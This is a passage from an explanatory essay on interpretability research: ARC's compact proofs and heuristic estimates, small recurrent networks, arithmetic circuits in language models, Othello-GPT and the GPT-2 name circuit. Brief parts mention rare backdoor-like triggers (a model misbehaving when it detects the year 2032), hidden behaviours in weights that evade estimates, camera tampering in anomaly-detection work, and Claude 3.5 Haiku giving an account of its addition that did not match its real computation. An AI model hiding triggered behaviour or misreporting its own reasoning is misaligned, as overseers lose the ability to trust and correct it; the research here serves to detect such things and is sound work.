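None of these proofs is much shorter than the network when length is measured in numbers instead of operations. Gross and colleagues count how many free numbers it would still take to describe the network fully if the explanation's assumptions held. Brute force leaves about a billion, because it treats the network as an arbitrary list of 64 scores for each of 16.8 million inputs. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000, which is twice the number of weights. The sub-cubic proofs leave between about 4,000 and 8,000, so the best of them still need about half as many numbers as the network has weights.

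Gross replies that an explanation should be compared with the complete record of running the network on every input, not with the list of weights. He considers an explanation good if it replaces that record with much less work. He points out that an explanation can even be larger than the network. Researchers sometimes rewrite a network's activity in terms of a much larger set of features, of which only a few are active on any given input. The rewritten network has more parts than the original but less to work through for each input.

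This changes the question about size rather than answering it. The original objection was about description length, by which the record is hardly longer than the weights, since they are enough to generate it. The record is long only for someone who has to work through it. A compact proof also cannot be shorter than the network in the original sense, because the program C has to read the weights. Gross suggests that the shortest proof one could aim for may have a length proportional to the number of weights.

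It does help with Bonini's own difficulty, tracing why his simulation did what it did. Someone who follows the argument behind the cubic proof knows why the network is right at least 95 percent of the time, and can leave the 34 million operations to a computer. But the guarantee doesn't cover the remaining 5 percent, or roughly 790,000 inputs. The network gets only about 13,000 inputs wrong, but a reader can't tell that from the proof. The inputs outside the guarantee matter most in a network that might behave dangerously on rare inputs.

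### Explanations that people cannot read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, does not require explanations to be understandable to people. ARC's *Competing with sampling* concedes that an explanation "could be as large as the neural net itself" and just as incomprehensible. The explanation only has to be in a formal language that an algorithm can use to work out how the network behaves.

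ARC wants to use such explanations to estimate how often a network will do something catastrophic. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and about three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities. Running the network until a catastrophe occurred would take around 10¹⁸ samples.

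ARC conjectures that an explanation can always do at least as well as sampling. Roughly, for every network there should be an explanation whose length is at most proportional to the number of weights, and from which an algorithm can estimate the network's average output with

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × (variance of the output),

in the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. For ε = 0.01, the algorithm has to match the accuracy of 10,000 random samples in the time they would take. It must also deduce its estimate from the network's structure rather than generalise from samples, although ARC has no formal definition of that requirement.

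This form of the conjecture has a loophole, because the explanation could just be the average. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, which acts as a question chosen at random after the explanation is complete, so the explanation must help with a range of questions. In another version, an algorithm has to find the explanation while the network trains, in about the time that training takes.

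ARC thus accepts that a complete explanation may be as large as the network, but holds that it can still be useful. However, people would have to trust an algorithm's conclusions without following the reasons for them. The conjecture is also unproven, and in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which sets out an earlier version of the programme, ARC saw "a good chance" that finding the explanations would be impossible.

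That earlier work gives another use for explanations nobody can read. Suppose a model predicts that cameras will keep showing a diamond in a vault. Normally this is because the diamond stays there, but a thief could also have tampered with the cameras. A computer could use an explanation of the normal cases to check whether the same reasons apply to a new prediction, even if no person understood them.

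### Gliders in the Game of Life

ARC once hoped that an explanation would never need more parameters than the model it explains, so 175 billion parameters would be enough to explain any behaviour of GPT-3. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* rejects this hope because of the Game of Life. The game takes place on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules take up perhaps 200 bits.

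ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes a simple case with two sensors 25 cells apart on a diagonal, each of which detects a live cell on 0.1 percent of steps. If the sensors were independent, the second would detect one exactly 100 steps after the first on 0.0001 percent of steps. In the example this happens on 0.01 percent of steps, a hundred times as often.

The reason is the glider, a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps and so covers the distance in 100 steps. If a tenth of the cells start out alive at random, a glider forms at a given place with a probability of about 0.004 percent, and often nothing gets in its way. Using that probability as the estimate gives 40 times the rate expected by chance, but less than half the actual rate. A computer can also apply this explanation to a single case by checking whether the five cells appeared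 and whether anything got in their way.

The glider is small, but another regularity might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. Writing down which of those cells are alive takes up to 250 bits, more than the rules take. In principle, an explanation can be longer than the rules by any amount.

ARC thinks such explanations may still be easy to find. A pattern must turn up often enough to cause a noticeable regularity, so a search about as long as the simulation should find it too. As with the Go player's training code, a short program can produce the long object given enough time. But this argument assumes the pattern arises by chance. Training might build a mechanism into a network that a random search would hardly ever find, so ARC wants to look for explanations during training.

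### Estimates that can be revised

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proofs are too strict for large networks, because they have to rule out every harmful interaction, even those nobody has reason to expect. Proving that something has no structure is often very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, though almost all mathematicians believe it.

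ARC proposes assuming there is no structure except where someone has pointed it out. This gives an estimate, which further discoveries can change. Gabriel Wu, then visiting ARC, produced such an estimate for the network that finds the largest number. It roughly follows the cubic proof, but estimates the leftover errors instead of assuming the worst. The result is much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' results are.

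The estimate can be wrong if the search behind it misses some of the network's structure. If someone has deliberately hidden a rare behaviour in the weights, an estimate that treats the unexplained part as random will miss it, whereas a valid proof can't overstate the network's accuracy. ARC hopes that a thorough enough search would make the estimates reliable, but it has not shown how to tell when a search is thorough enough.

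ARC compares explanations by adding up, in bits, how much each one assumes and how surprising the behaviour remains given that explanation. ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that always outputs "true". With no explanation, its 256 correct outputs are as surprising as 256 coin flips that all come up heads, for a total of 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs "true" three times in four, takes 1 bit and lowers the total to about 107. The complete explanation is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other. Pointing out the matching gates takes 23 bits and leaves nothing surprising about the output.

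This also means that a lookup table is a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total, even though a table of memorised facts takes many bits. Facts about which sport each athlete plays would largely be such a case.

### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

People had to write the early proofs by hand, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes this as the main obstacle to using them on larger models. The paper starts from a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity in all layers of a model using a shared set of features. In the interview, Gross explained that a proof could then go through the features instead of the inputs one by one, as long as the features don't affect each other much. Checking every pair takes work proportional to the square of the number of features. He expected the resulting guarantees to be useless in practice,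 but thought researchers could look at the pairs with the largest errors to see where the explanation was incomplete.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reaches a model the size of GPT-2, far larger than a network of 8,320 weights. At that scale, it verifies only how the model closes quotation marks, and only for a fixed set of inputs. The researchers also built the verified circuit themselves and added it to the model, leaving the model's own mechanism for the task in place. Their proof therefore shows that a large model can contain a part that a computer can check, but it doesn't explain the mechanism that the model learned in training.

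ARC has moved further towards estimates. Hilton (2025) describes experiments on language models with one to four layers in *Low probability estimation*. He argues that methods that look inside a model are more promising than sampling for very rare failures, such as a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. By the end of 2025, ARC also had an algorithm that matched sampling on some mathematical problems with random components, such as estimating what share of a space satisfies many randomly chosen constraints. ARC has since launched a contest with the company AIcrowd to improve its estimates for MLPs with random weights. These networks are a good test of how to handle structureless noise, but they are untrained, so they contain no learned structure to explain.

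## Finding the second-largest number: a 432-parameter network not yet fully explained

In January 2026 ARC released *AlgZoo*, a set of very small networks, most of which nobody had fully explained. They have 8 to 1,408 weights and are trained on four simple tasks. Even the biggest has only a sixth as many weights as the network that finds the largest of four numbers. ARC argues that the field has put too much effort into partly understanding enormous networks and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. A large language model can easily do all four tasks, so ARC thinks anyone hoping to explain such a model completely must first be able to explain these networks.

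### A network that reads one number at a time

ARC has spent longest on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For 0.3, 1.2, 0.5, 0.4, the answer is the third position. These are recurrent networks, which read their inputs one at a time and apply the same weights at every step. Between steps, the network keeps a short list of numbers h, one for each neuron. The list starts at zero, and each new input x changes it to

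new h = ReLU(W h + u x),

where u contains one weight per neuron and W one weight for every ordered pair of neurons, including each neuron with itself. After the last input, a third set of weights, V, turns the final list into a score for each position, V h, and the highest score is the network's answer.

A network with d neurons that reads n numbers therefore has d + d² + nd weights. Two neurons and two numbers give 10 weights, four neurons and three numbers give 32, and 16 neurons and ten numbers give 432. The inputs are drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero.

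### ARC's standard for full understanding

For ARC, explaining why a network performs well means deducing an estimate of its accuracy from its weights, which is called a mechanistic estimate. Estimates can be poor. For a list of ten numbers, one could estimate 10 percent without looking at the weights, because there are ten possible answers. ARC therefore grades estimates in two ways.

One way to judge an explanation is to compare it with random sampling, as ARC's conjecture does. Running the 432-weight network once takes about 2,900 multiplications. Ten thousand runs take 29 million, a fraction of a second on a laptop, and typically give the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. An explanation must estimate the accuracy at least as closely with no more computation. A single estimate might be right by luck, so the method must also succeed on average over similar networks.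 ARC supplies five more networks of the same design to test this, and suggests adding noise to the weights as a check that takes less computation.

The other is surprise accounting, which gives a total in bits and which ARC also used for the circuit of logic gates. ARC counts a network as fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that went into choosing the weights. For example, if only one in 2⁴⁰ random settings of the weights performed as well, training would have supplied about 40 bits. The number of bits of optimization is hard to determine for a real network, but it can't exceed the number of bits used to store the weights. At 32 bits per weight, the limit for the 432-weight network is 13,824 bits.

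### Ten weights explained in 40 bits

In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC built a network by hand that always finds it. Call its two neurons A and B. At each step they become

new A = ReLU(x − A + B) and new B = ReLU(−x + A − B).

After the network reads the first number x₀, one of the neurons A and B holds |x₀| and the other holds zero, with A − B = x₀. After it reads the second number x₁, A holds ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and B holds ReLU(x₀ − x₁), so A − B = x₁ − x₀. The network scores the first position as A − B and the second as B − A, so the first position scores higher exactly when the first number is smaller.

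The trained network has weights with the same signs, but their sizes do not match perfectly. The difference between its two scores is

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four regions, knowing which of the two is larger is enough to show that the network always answers correctly. The other two regions contain the close calls, where x₀ is nearly equal to x₁. There a₀ and a₁ agree to about one part in 2,048. The line at which the network changes its answer is therefore tilted very slightly, and the network errs only in the two thin slivers between that line and the correct one. They make up 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. Getting that precision from sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

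The explanation uses about 40 bits:

- 10 for the signs of the weights
- 4 for whether each weight between neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 for which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in the four easy regions
- 22 for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each

ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimization done by training, since training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal. The ten weights take up 320 bits, at 32 bits each. But the 40 bits explain only why the network is accurate, and they aren't enough to reconstruct its exact scores.

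### Thirty-two weights

The network with four neurons finds the second-largest of three numbers 98.5 percent of the time. It already has too many regions for ARC to accept an explanation that goes through them all, but its weights have approximate symmetries that allow one check to replace several. ARC produced two estimates of the accuracy, using different symmetries and different amounts of computation, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than about the smaller one. The analysis also led to a hand-built version with 99.99 percent accuracy.

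### Running maxima in the 432-weight network

The network that reads ten numbers is right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC looked for neurons that hold something recognizable and found five whose strong connections are almost all with each other. With their weights rounded to 0, 1 or −1, these neurons follow the rules below, where a₂ is the value of neuron 2 before the new number x arrives:

new a₂ = ReLU(a₂ + a₄)
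new a₄ = ReLU(x − a₂ − a₄)
new a₇ = ReLU(a₂ + a₄ − x)
new a₆ = ReLU(a₂ − x)
new a₁ = ReLU(a₂ + a₄ + a₆ − a₇ − x)

Neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. Neuron 2 holds the old record and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number beats it, so their sum is the new record. This is how the rules work out for a list of four numbers:

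| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Neuron 7 holds the record minus the latest number. Neurons 6 and 1 hold the same difference, but neuron 6 leaves the second-latest number out of the record and neuron 1 leaves out the third-latest. In the last row, the third-latest number, 1.2, is the largest. Without it the record is 0.5, so neuron 1 holds 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1.

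Leaving out one number changes the maximum only if that number is the largest, in which case the maximum falls to the second-largest. Taking the maximum with each number left out in turn therefore shows which number is the largest and the value of the second-largest, but the network must still compute the second-largest number's position. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten of these maxima, using 22 neurons instead of 16, and is right 99 percent of the time.

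### Why the features do not give the accuracy

ARC could not turn these findings into an adequate estimate. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, so nobody could separate small groups of them in the same way. ARC also could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those of the hand-built one. The rules rely on rounded weights, and the rounding errors matter more for neurons that depend on several others. The network is wrong on 4.7 percent of lists, and a simple account of how it finds a maximum does not identify which ones.

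ARC went through the ten-weight network's regions one by one, but that is not possible here. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, and every combination of these can require a separate check. Sixteen neurons over ten steps make 160 ReLUs, which allow 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁸. Most of them probably never occur. The ten-weight network has only six regions, although its four ReLUs allow 16 combinations. But the number of regions still grows exponentially with the number of steps. If it tripled at each step, ten steps would give 59,049 regions, and using one bit for each would take over four times as many bits as the weights. Checking them all would also soon take longer than sampling.

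Recurrent networks may be especially hard to analyze because they use the same weights at every step. ARC expects even those with random weights to be much harder to analyze than random MLPs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports estimates for random MLPs that beat sampling. Recurrent networks can in principle carry out any computation, and ARC thinks interesting structure is far more likely to arise by chance in them than in MLPs.

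### Attempts by readers

ARC challenged others to find a method that estimates the 432-weight network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. One reader soon reported that four neurons closely follow a sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, weighted according to how long ago the largest appeared. The fit had an R² of 0.992 but was worse on some subsets of the data. The reader could only partly explain how the network's weights produce this pattern, and did not know how the network keeps track of positions.

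Another reader, Martin Keane, set every number in a list to zero except the two largest, and found that the network then made no mistakes. The final values of the neurons trace a spiral as the positions of the two numbers change, and the network reads the position from the angle. A smaller signal helps it distinguish the second-largest number from the largest. Keane also found that the pattern of active ReLUs is quite stable after a large number arrives, which made it possible to merge the remaining steps into one linear formula for each pair of positions. These 90 formulas replace an enormous number of cases.

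But Keane's formulas contain only the two largest numbers, and with only those two the network is always right. An accuracy estimate based on the formulas would presumably be 100 percent instead of 95.3. The network's mistakes must come from interference by the other eight numbers.

Many of the readers' findings also came from watching the network run, whereas ARC requires an explanation to deduce even a correlation between two neurons from the weights.

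No one appears to have met the challenge since. In a talk at the end of August, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described the networks as uninterpreted, and none of the later posts listed on ARC's website announces a solution.

### Irreducible complexity, immature methods or too strict a standard

A complete description of this network would be short even if its weights could not be compressed. At 32 bits each, the 432 weights take up 1.7 kilobytes, about a page of text, and the training code is probably longer than that. So length is not what makes the network hard to explain, which is Bonini's difficulty again on a much smaller scale.

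People understand the hand-built network, so the task itself does not rule out an explanation. That network makes only about a fifth as many mistakes as the trained one, but it has six more neurons and, if its design is otherwise the same, 726 weights instead of 432. The trained network may be harder to follow partly because it has fewer neurons and must use each one in several calculations. Building a better network does not explain how the trained one uses its 16 neurons or when it fails.

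ARC's standard is already looser than a proof, and Hilton presents matching the accuracy of sampling as a "practical intermediate target" on the way to complete understanding. One could still object that the standard is too strict. Someone who knew what all 16 neurons do might reasonably claim to understand the network, yet be unable to calculate its accuracy faster than a laptop can sample it. Sampling is especially hard to beat for small networks because running them takes so little compute. But a looser standard might also accept Keane's account, which misses all of the network's mistakes.

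The failure to fully explain this network so far suggests immature methods more than irreducible complexity. Few people have tried, and the readers' attempts found regularities that ARC had not described. Multiplication modulo 113 also seemed to need every frequency until someone rearranged the numbers. ARC expects a solution to combine the search for features with region-by-region checks that exploit symmetries. It expects an algorithm to do most of this, but does not have one yet.

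In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 statement, ARC's executive director calls it very likely that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that the explanation is not much harder to find than the regularity itself, which training finds. Another ARC researcher wrote the same year that the organization did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of detecting structure and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

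## Arithmetic in language models: one algorithm or many heuristics

Each network in ARC's collection trains on a single task. A language model learns arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and can often complete "36+59=" with 95 without writing out any steps. The small networks that learned modular addition used angles at a few frequencies for every sum. A short formula may explain how a language model adds if it does something similar. But if it relies on heuristics, which are narrow rules that each help with some sums, an explanation has to list them.

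### Thousands of narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The prompts covered the four basic operations and used whole numbers up to 300, each of which is a single token for these models. Both Llama models got 97 percent of additions right, compared with 30 percent for Pythia and 23 percent for GPT-J.

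To locate the calculation, the researchers replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on another problem. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final token, where MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. The researchers also measured how strongly the right answer was supported by these components alone. The components scored 0.96 on a scale where 0 is the model with every component held at its average activity and 1 is the intact model. This score is not the share of problems solved. The experiments show where the calculation happens but don't explain how it works.

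Only about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers turned out to matter much for any one operation, or 3,200 in all. A program then tried to match each neuron to a rule, such as "the result lies between 150 and 180":

1. It recorded how strongly the neuron responded to every pair of numbers.
2. For rules about which answers a neuron promotes, it multiplied each response by the neuron's effect on the right answer's score.
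3. If the rule covered k problems, it picked the k problems with the highest values.
4. It assigned the rule to the neuron if at least 60 percent of those problems were ones the rule covered.

Other rules concern remainders ("the first number leaves 2 when divided by 5"), particular digits, or two equal numbers. The program found at least one rule for 91 percent of the neurons. The 60 percent threshold is lenient because up to 40 percent of a neuron's strongest responses can fall outside its rule.

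Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 points, from 95 percent, and usually lowered accuracy less on other problems. Each problem falls under several rules, so the remaining neurons could often still produce the answer. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off neurons from all the rules that applied to a given problem, accuracy fell much further. In Pythia, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

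This is good evidence that the neurons matter for the problems their rules describe. But the experiments don't show that the rules as stated would give the right answers, because they removed neurons rather than replacing them with their rules. A list of rules that leaves out their strengths also can't predict the model's errors. On average, problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had more applicable neurons than those it got right, but the neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer.

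### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as well as Llama3.1-8B, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They argue that the models add with the clock procedure known from modular addition.

In their account, a model represents a number a by nine values:

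a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A point that moves along a line while going round a circle traces a helix, and this representation is a helix with four circles. The circle with T = 10 gives a number's last digit, and the circle with T = 100 gives its rough size.

To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark took GPT-J's activity for the first number in one sum and inserted it into a run on a different sum. At the most effective layer, this raised the score of the original sum's answer by 8.34. Inserting only the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the nine directions that capture the most variation in the activity and 3.09 for a curve built from powers of the number. Nine values therefore carry most of the information about a number that GPT-J uses when it adds, although its activity at each token consists of 4,096 values.

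Attention then brings the helices for a and b to the final token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. The researchers could not isolate how the MLPs combine the two helices, the central step of the procedure. They also found that the helix for a + b accounted for less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models, and they acknowledge that the clock may be one method among several.

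The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A wave with period 5 that peaks at 2 also peaks at 7, 12 and 17, so it matches the rule "leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5". Waves fit other rules less well. For example, a wave with period 100 can't by itself describe a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 but not between 50 and 80, because the wave has the same values in both ranges.

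### Working through 36 + 59

In 2025 Anthropic described how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes this sum. The researchers rewrote the model's activity in terms of features, most of which respond to something recognizable, and traced which ones influenced the answer. They found two main paths:

- **Approximate size.** Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92.
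- **Last digit.** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5.

Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the paths together give 95 without carrying a 1. The approximate path can be off by as much as four and the answer will still be right.

When the researchers reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model output 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92, so the two-path account is incomplete. When the model was asked how it had found the answer, its explanation was the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which did not match the steps the researchers had traced.

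The last-digit path needs a separate entry for 6 + 9 because a neuron responds only if its inputs add up to more than zero. If a neuron responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its totals for those sums are both above zero. Its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 are made up of the same four contributions, so at least one of them must also be above zero, and the neuron also responds to a sum that isn't 5. No single step can therefore detect every sum of 5 and nothing else. The model first needs entries for particular pairs, and there are 55 pairs of digits if order doesn't matter.

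The model can use the same entry in many contexts. The feature for 6 + 9 also helps it predict that volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960 appeared in 1995, and the feature is active in tables of astronomical measurements. The list of entries is therefore shorter than it would be if every context had its own entries. Anthropic has not explained how the model recognizes that such texts call for addition.

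### How long the list is

None of these studies gives a length for its explanation, but their neuron counts allow a rough estimate.

| Description | What it covers | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| "Add the numbers", with a list of errors | Llama3.1-8B's answers to 10,000 sums | 0.4 KB |
| One rule per neuron, in English | 3,200 neurons for one operation in Llama3-8B | 240 KB |
| Waves fitted to each neuron | Inputs to 4,587 neurons in GPT-J | 250 KB |
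| The weights themselves | The same 3,200 neurons in Llama3-8B | 79 MB |

Llama3.1-8B gets 98 percent of the 10,000 sums right, so the first description needs to record only about 200 wrong answers, but it does not explain how the model adds.

The second estimate allows 75 characters per neuron, enough for "Neuron 12,439 in layer 24 responds when the result is between 150 and 180." The rules for all four operations would take up a little under a megabyte, or one thick book. Each rule is quick to understand, and the list for one operation is over 300 times shorter than the weights it describes.

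Describing the neurons with waves takes about as much space as describing them with rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted each neuron with 27 numbers, and using these fits in place of the neurons' actual inputs preserved about 75 percent of the accuracy. Trigonometry makes the procedure quick to state, but a description of how thousands of neurons carry it out is still long. Their description also leaves out the neurons' outputs to the rest of the model.

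The list of rules omits the connections between neurons as well as their strengths. Some neurons directly support certain answers, and their effects can mostly be added up. Others pass information to later neurons, and the list doesn't record which. The 3,200 neurons form 4.8 million pairs in different layers. If only one pair in a hundred mattered, there would be 48,000 connections to describe, 15 times the number of rules. Anthropic's results are somewhat encouraging. In a smaller, 18-layer model, its researchers identified 2,931 features involved in two-digit addition and could make sense of most of the direct connections between them.

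A long list can have a short description if its entries follow a pattern. For example, the rule "add the digits and keep the last one" gives all 55 entries for pairs of digits.

### Othello-GPT

A similar dispute concerns a network trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The network, Othello-GPT, is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million weights. It reads a game as a list of the squares played, such as C3, C4, D5, and predicts which moves are legal next. Its training games consisted of random legal moves, and it never received a picture of the board.

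Yet researchers can read the board from the network's activity. For each square, a weighted sum of the activity shows whether it is empty, holds a disc of the player to move, or holds an opponent's disc. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* warns that such readings mainly detect features useful for classification, which the network might not use. Editing the activity is a stronger test of whether the network uses them. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, changed the activity along the directions that encode the board, and the network then almost always predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

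*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, found that the network uses many local rules both to work out the board and to apply the rules of Othello, so the explanation may be longer than the evidence above suggests. One is roughly that if a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct its errors.

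For the second stage, the researchers counted 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal. They found 610 neurons that each detect a group of these patterns almost perfectly. But switching off these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5 percentage points on average, so each has little effect alone. Their best guess is that the network uses independent heuristics, though they could not rule out a compact algorithm as well.

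A short rule describes all 1,036 patterns. Each is an empty square, then one or more of the opponent's discs in a line, then one of the player's own. Counting these lines from all 64 squares in all eight directions gives 1,036. One reader of the report argued that any program looks like a mass of unrelated checks when a computer carries out all its steps at once. If a short rule generates the whole list, he suggested, the network may be running an algorithm in parallel. However, the rule does not determine which neuron detects which patterns, so a full account of the network would still need a list.

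Another reader pointed out that Othello-GPT could hardly follow the obvious procedure of updating the board after every move. A game can last 60 moves, and the network has only eight layers. It cannot feed the board it computed for one move back into its early layers for the next. Rules that are probably right, with later corrections, may be close to the best a network of this design can do.

### Tests for general laws

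In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks that predict sequences well also rely on the laws behind those sequences. They assigned 0 or 1 at random to Othello boards and fine-tuned networks on a few examples. A network that relied on the board should give the same answer for any two games that lead to the same board. A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 out of 1 on this test, no better than the 0.71 of a transformer without that training.

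In another experiment, they fine-tuned a network to output the whole board. The network often got some discs wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. This is compatible with Baldwin's result, because Othello-GPT may represent only as much of the board as it needs to find legal moves, without using the board as a basis for learning other tasks.

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which by Newton's law is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of their distance. When they searched for a formula that fitted the network's predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one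 mass, and did not involve distance.

The choice of task may partly explain the failure. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but its path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on that mass, so its positions reveal very little about the mass. Fine-tuning also tests what a network learns easily rather than what it already computes. Still, the experiment shows why researchers can't assume that a network contains the law that generated its data.

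### More training and larger models

Nikankin and colleagues checked whether Pythia-6.9B, whose developers saved copies throughout training, switched methods partway through, as the modular addition networks had. They found no such switch between step 23,000, when Pythia first did arithmetic reasonably well, and step 143,000, when training ended. The final set of heuristics built up gradually, and switching off the neurons whose heuristics applied to a problem lowered accuracy at every stage. But Pythia still got most of their addition problems wrong at the end of training, so it is weak evidence about how better models learn to add.

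Llama3-70B is a better test because it has almost nine times as many weights as Llama3-8B and got 99 percent of multiplications right, compared with 84 percent for Llama3-8B. Nikankin and colleagues found much the same mechanism in both, and suggest that the larger model has a more sophisticated collection of heuristics. Anthropic also found the same structure for addition in its 18-layer model and in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with clearer patterns in Haiku. In these cases, larger models seem to have better heuristics rather than a single algorithm.

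That may not hold for the much larger models of 2026, or for models that tokenize numbers differently. Gemma-2-9B, for example, tokenizes each digit separately, so it needs extra steps to combine the digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark expect that models of different sizes may also learn different algorithms.

Training can produce more general procedures in other tasks. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero represents good future moves, and that in some positions its choice of the next move depends heavily on these representations. A list of rules about the current position would miss this part of how it plays.

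## Single behaviours in language models and the size of their circuits

A list of the rules that Llama3-8B uses for one arithmetic operation would take up about 240 kilobytes. Other behaviours, such as repeating a name or closing a quotation mark, seem much simpler, and researchers have tried to isolate the circuit behind each. The explanation of a single behaviour might fit on a page even if a complete explanation of the language model is enormous.

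### A name in GPT-2 small

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit that produces this name in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights and 144 attention heads. On sentences like this, the model gives the correct name a higher probability than the repeated name 99.3 percent of the time, and the correct name is typically about 35 times as probable.

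They found 26 heads that matter. Sixteen of them carry out the main procedure:

1. Nine heads detect that "John" has already occurred.
2. Four heads bring this information to the final token, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. Three heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Two more heads work against the answer by lowering the score of whichever name they attend to. The last eight are backups, which took over when Wang and colleagues disabled the three copying heads, so the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5 percent. The researchers suspect this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns to work without them.

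The circuit was tested by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences with unrelated names. The circuit's 26 heads kept 87 percent of the preference for the right name, measured on a logarithmic scale, so the right name was typically about 22 times as likely as the wrong one, compared with 35 times in the full model.

A circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads, did about as well, but it is a worse account of the model. If someone removes the copying heads from both, the model still finds the name and the small circuit doesn't. Even the 26-head circuit failed the hardest version of this test, in which Wang and colleagues searched for the removals that would make the circuit and the model differ most. Some removals produced a gap of 87 percent of the original preference.

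A description of what the 26 heads do fits on a page, but each head contains about 197,000 weights, and the description doesn't show how those weights produce the head's behaviour. The experiments also left the MLPs running, and these hold almost half of the model's weights. Disabling any one MLP after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them stopped the model from doing the task, so they contribute something the description leaves out.

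Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict how to make the model fail. If the model works by avoiding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause mistakes. Adding "Mary had a good day" to the passage raised the share of wrong names from 0.7 percent to 23 percent, though the researchers concede that someone could have thought of this without the circuit.

### Attribution graphs

In 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing what the MLPs contribute, which is also how its researchers studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe these steps:

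1. Train a substitute for the MLPs, built from features. Each feature reads the model's activity at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A penalty during training keeps nearly all features at zero on any given token.
2. Run the original model on one prompt. Record which tokens each attention head attends to, and keep this fixed. Wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's, add an error term that makes up the difference.
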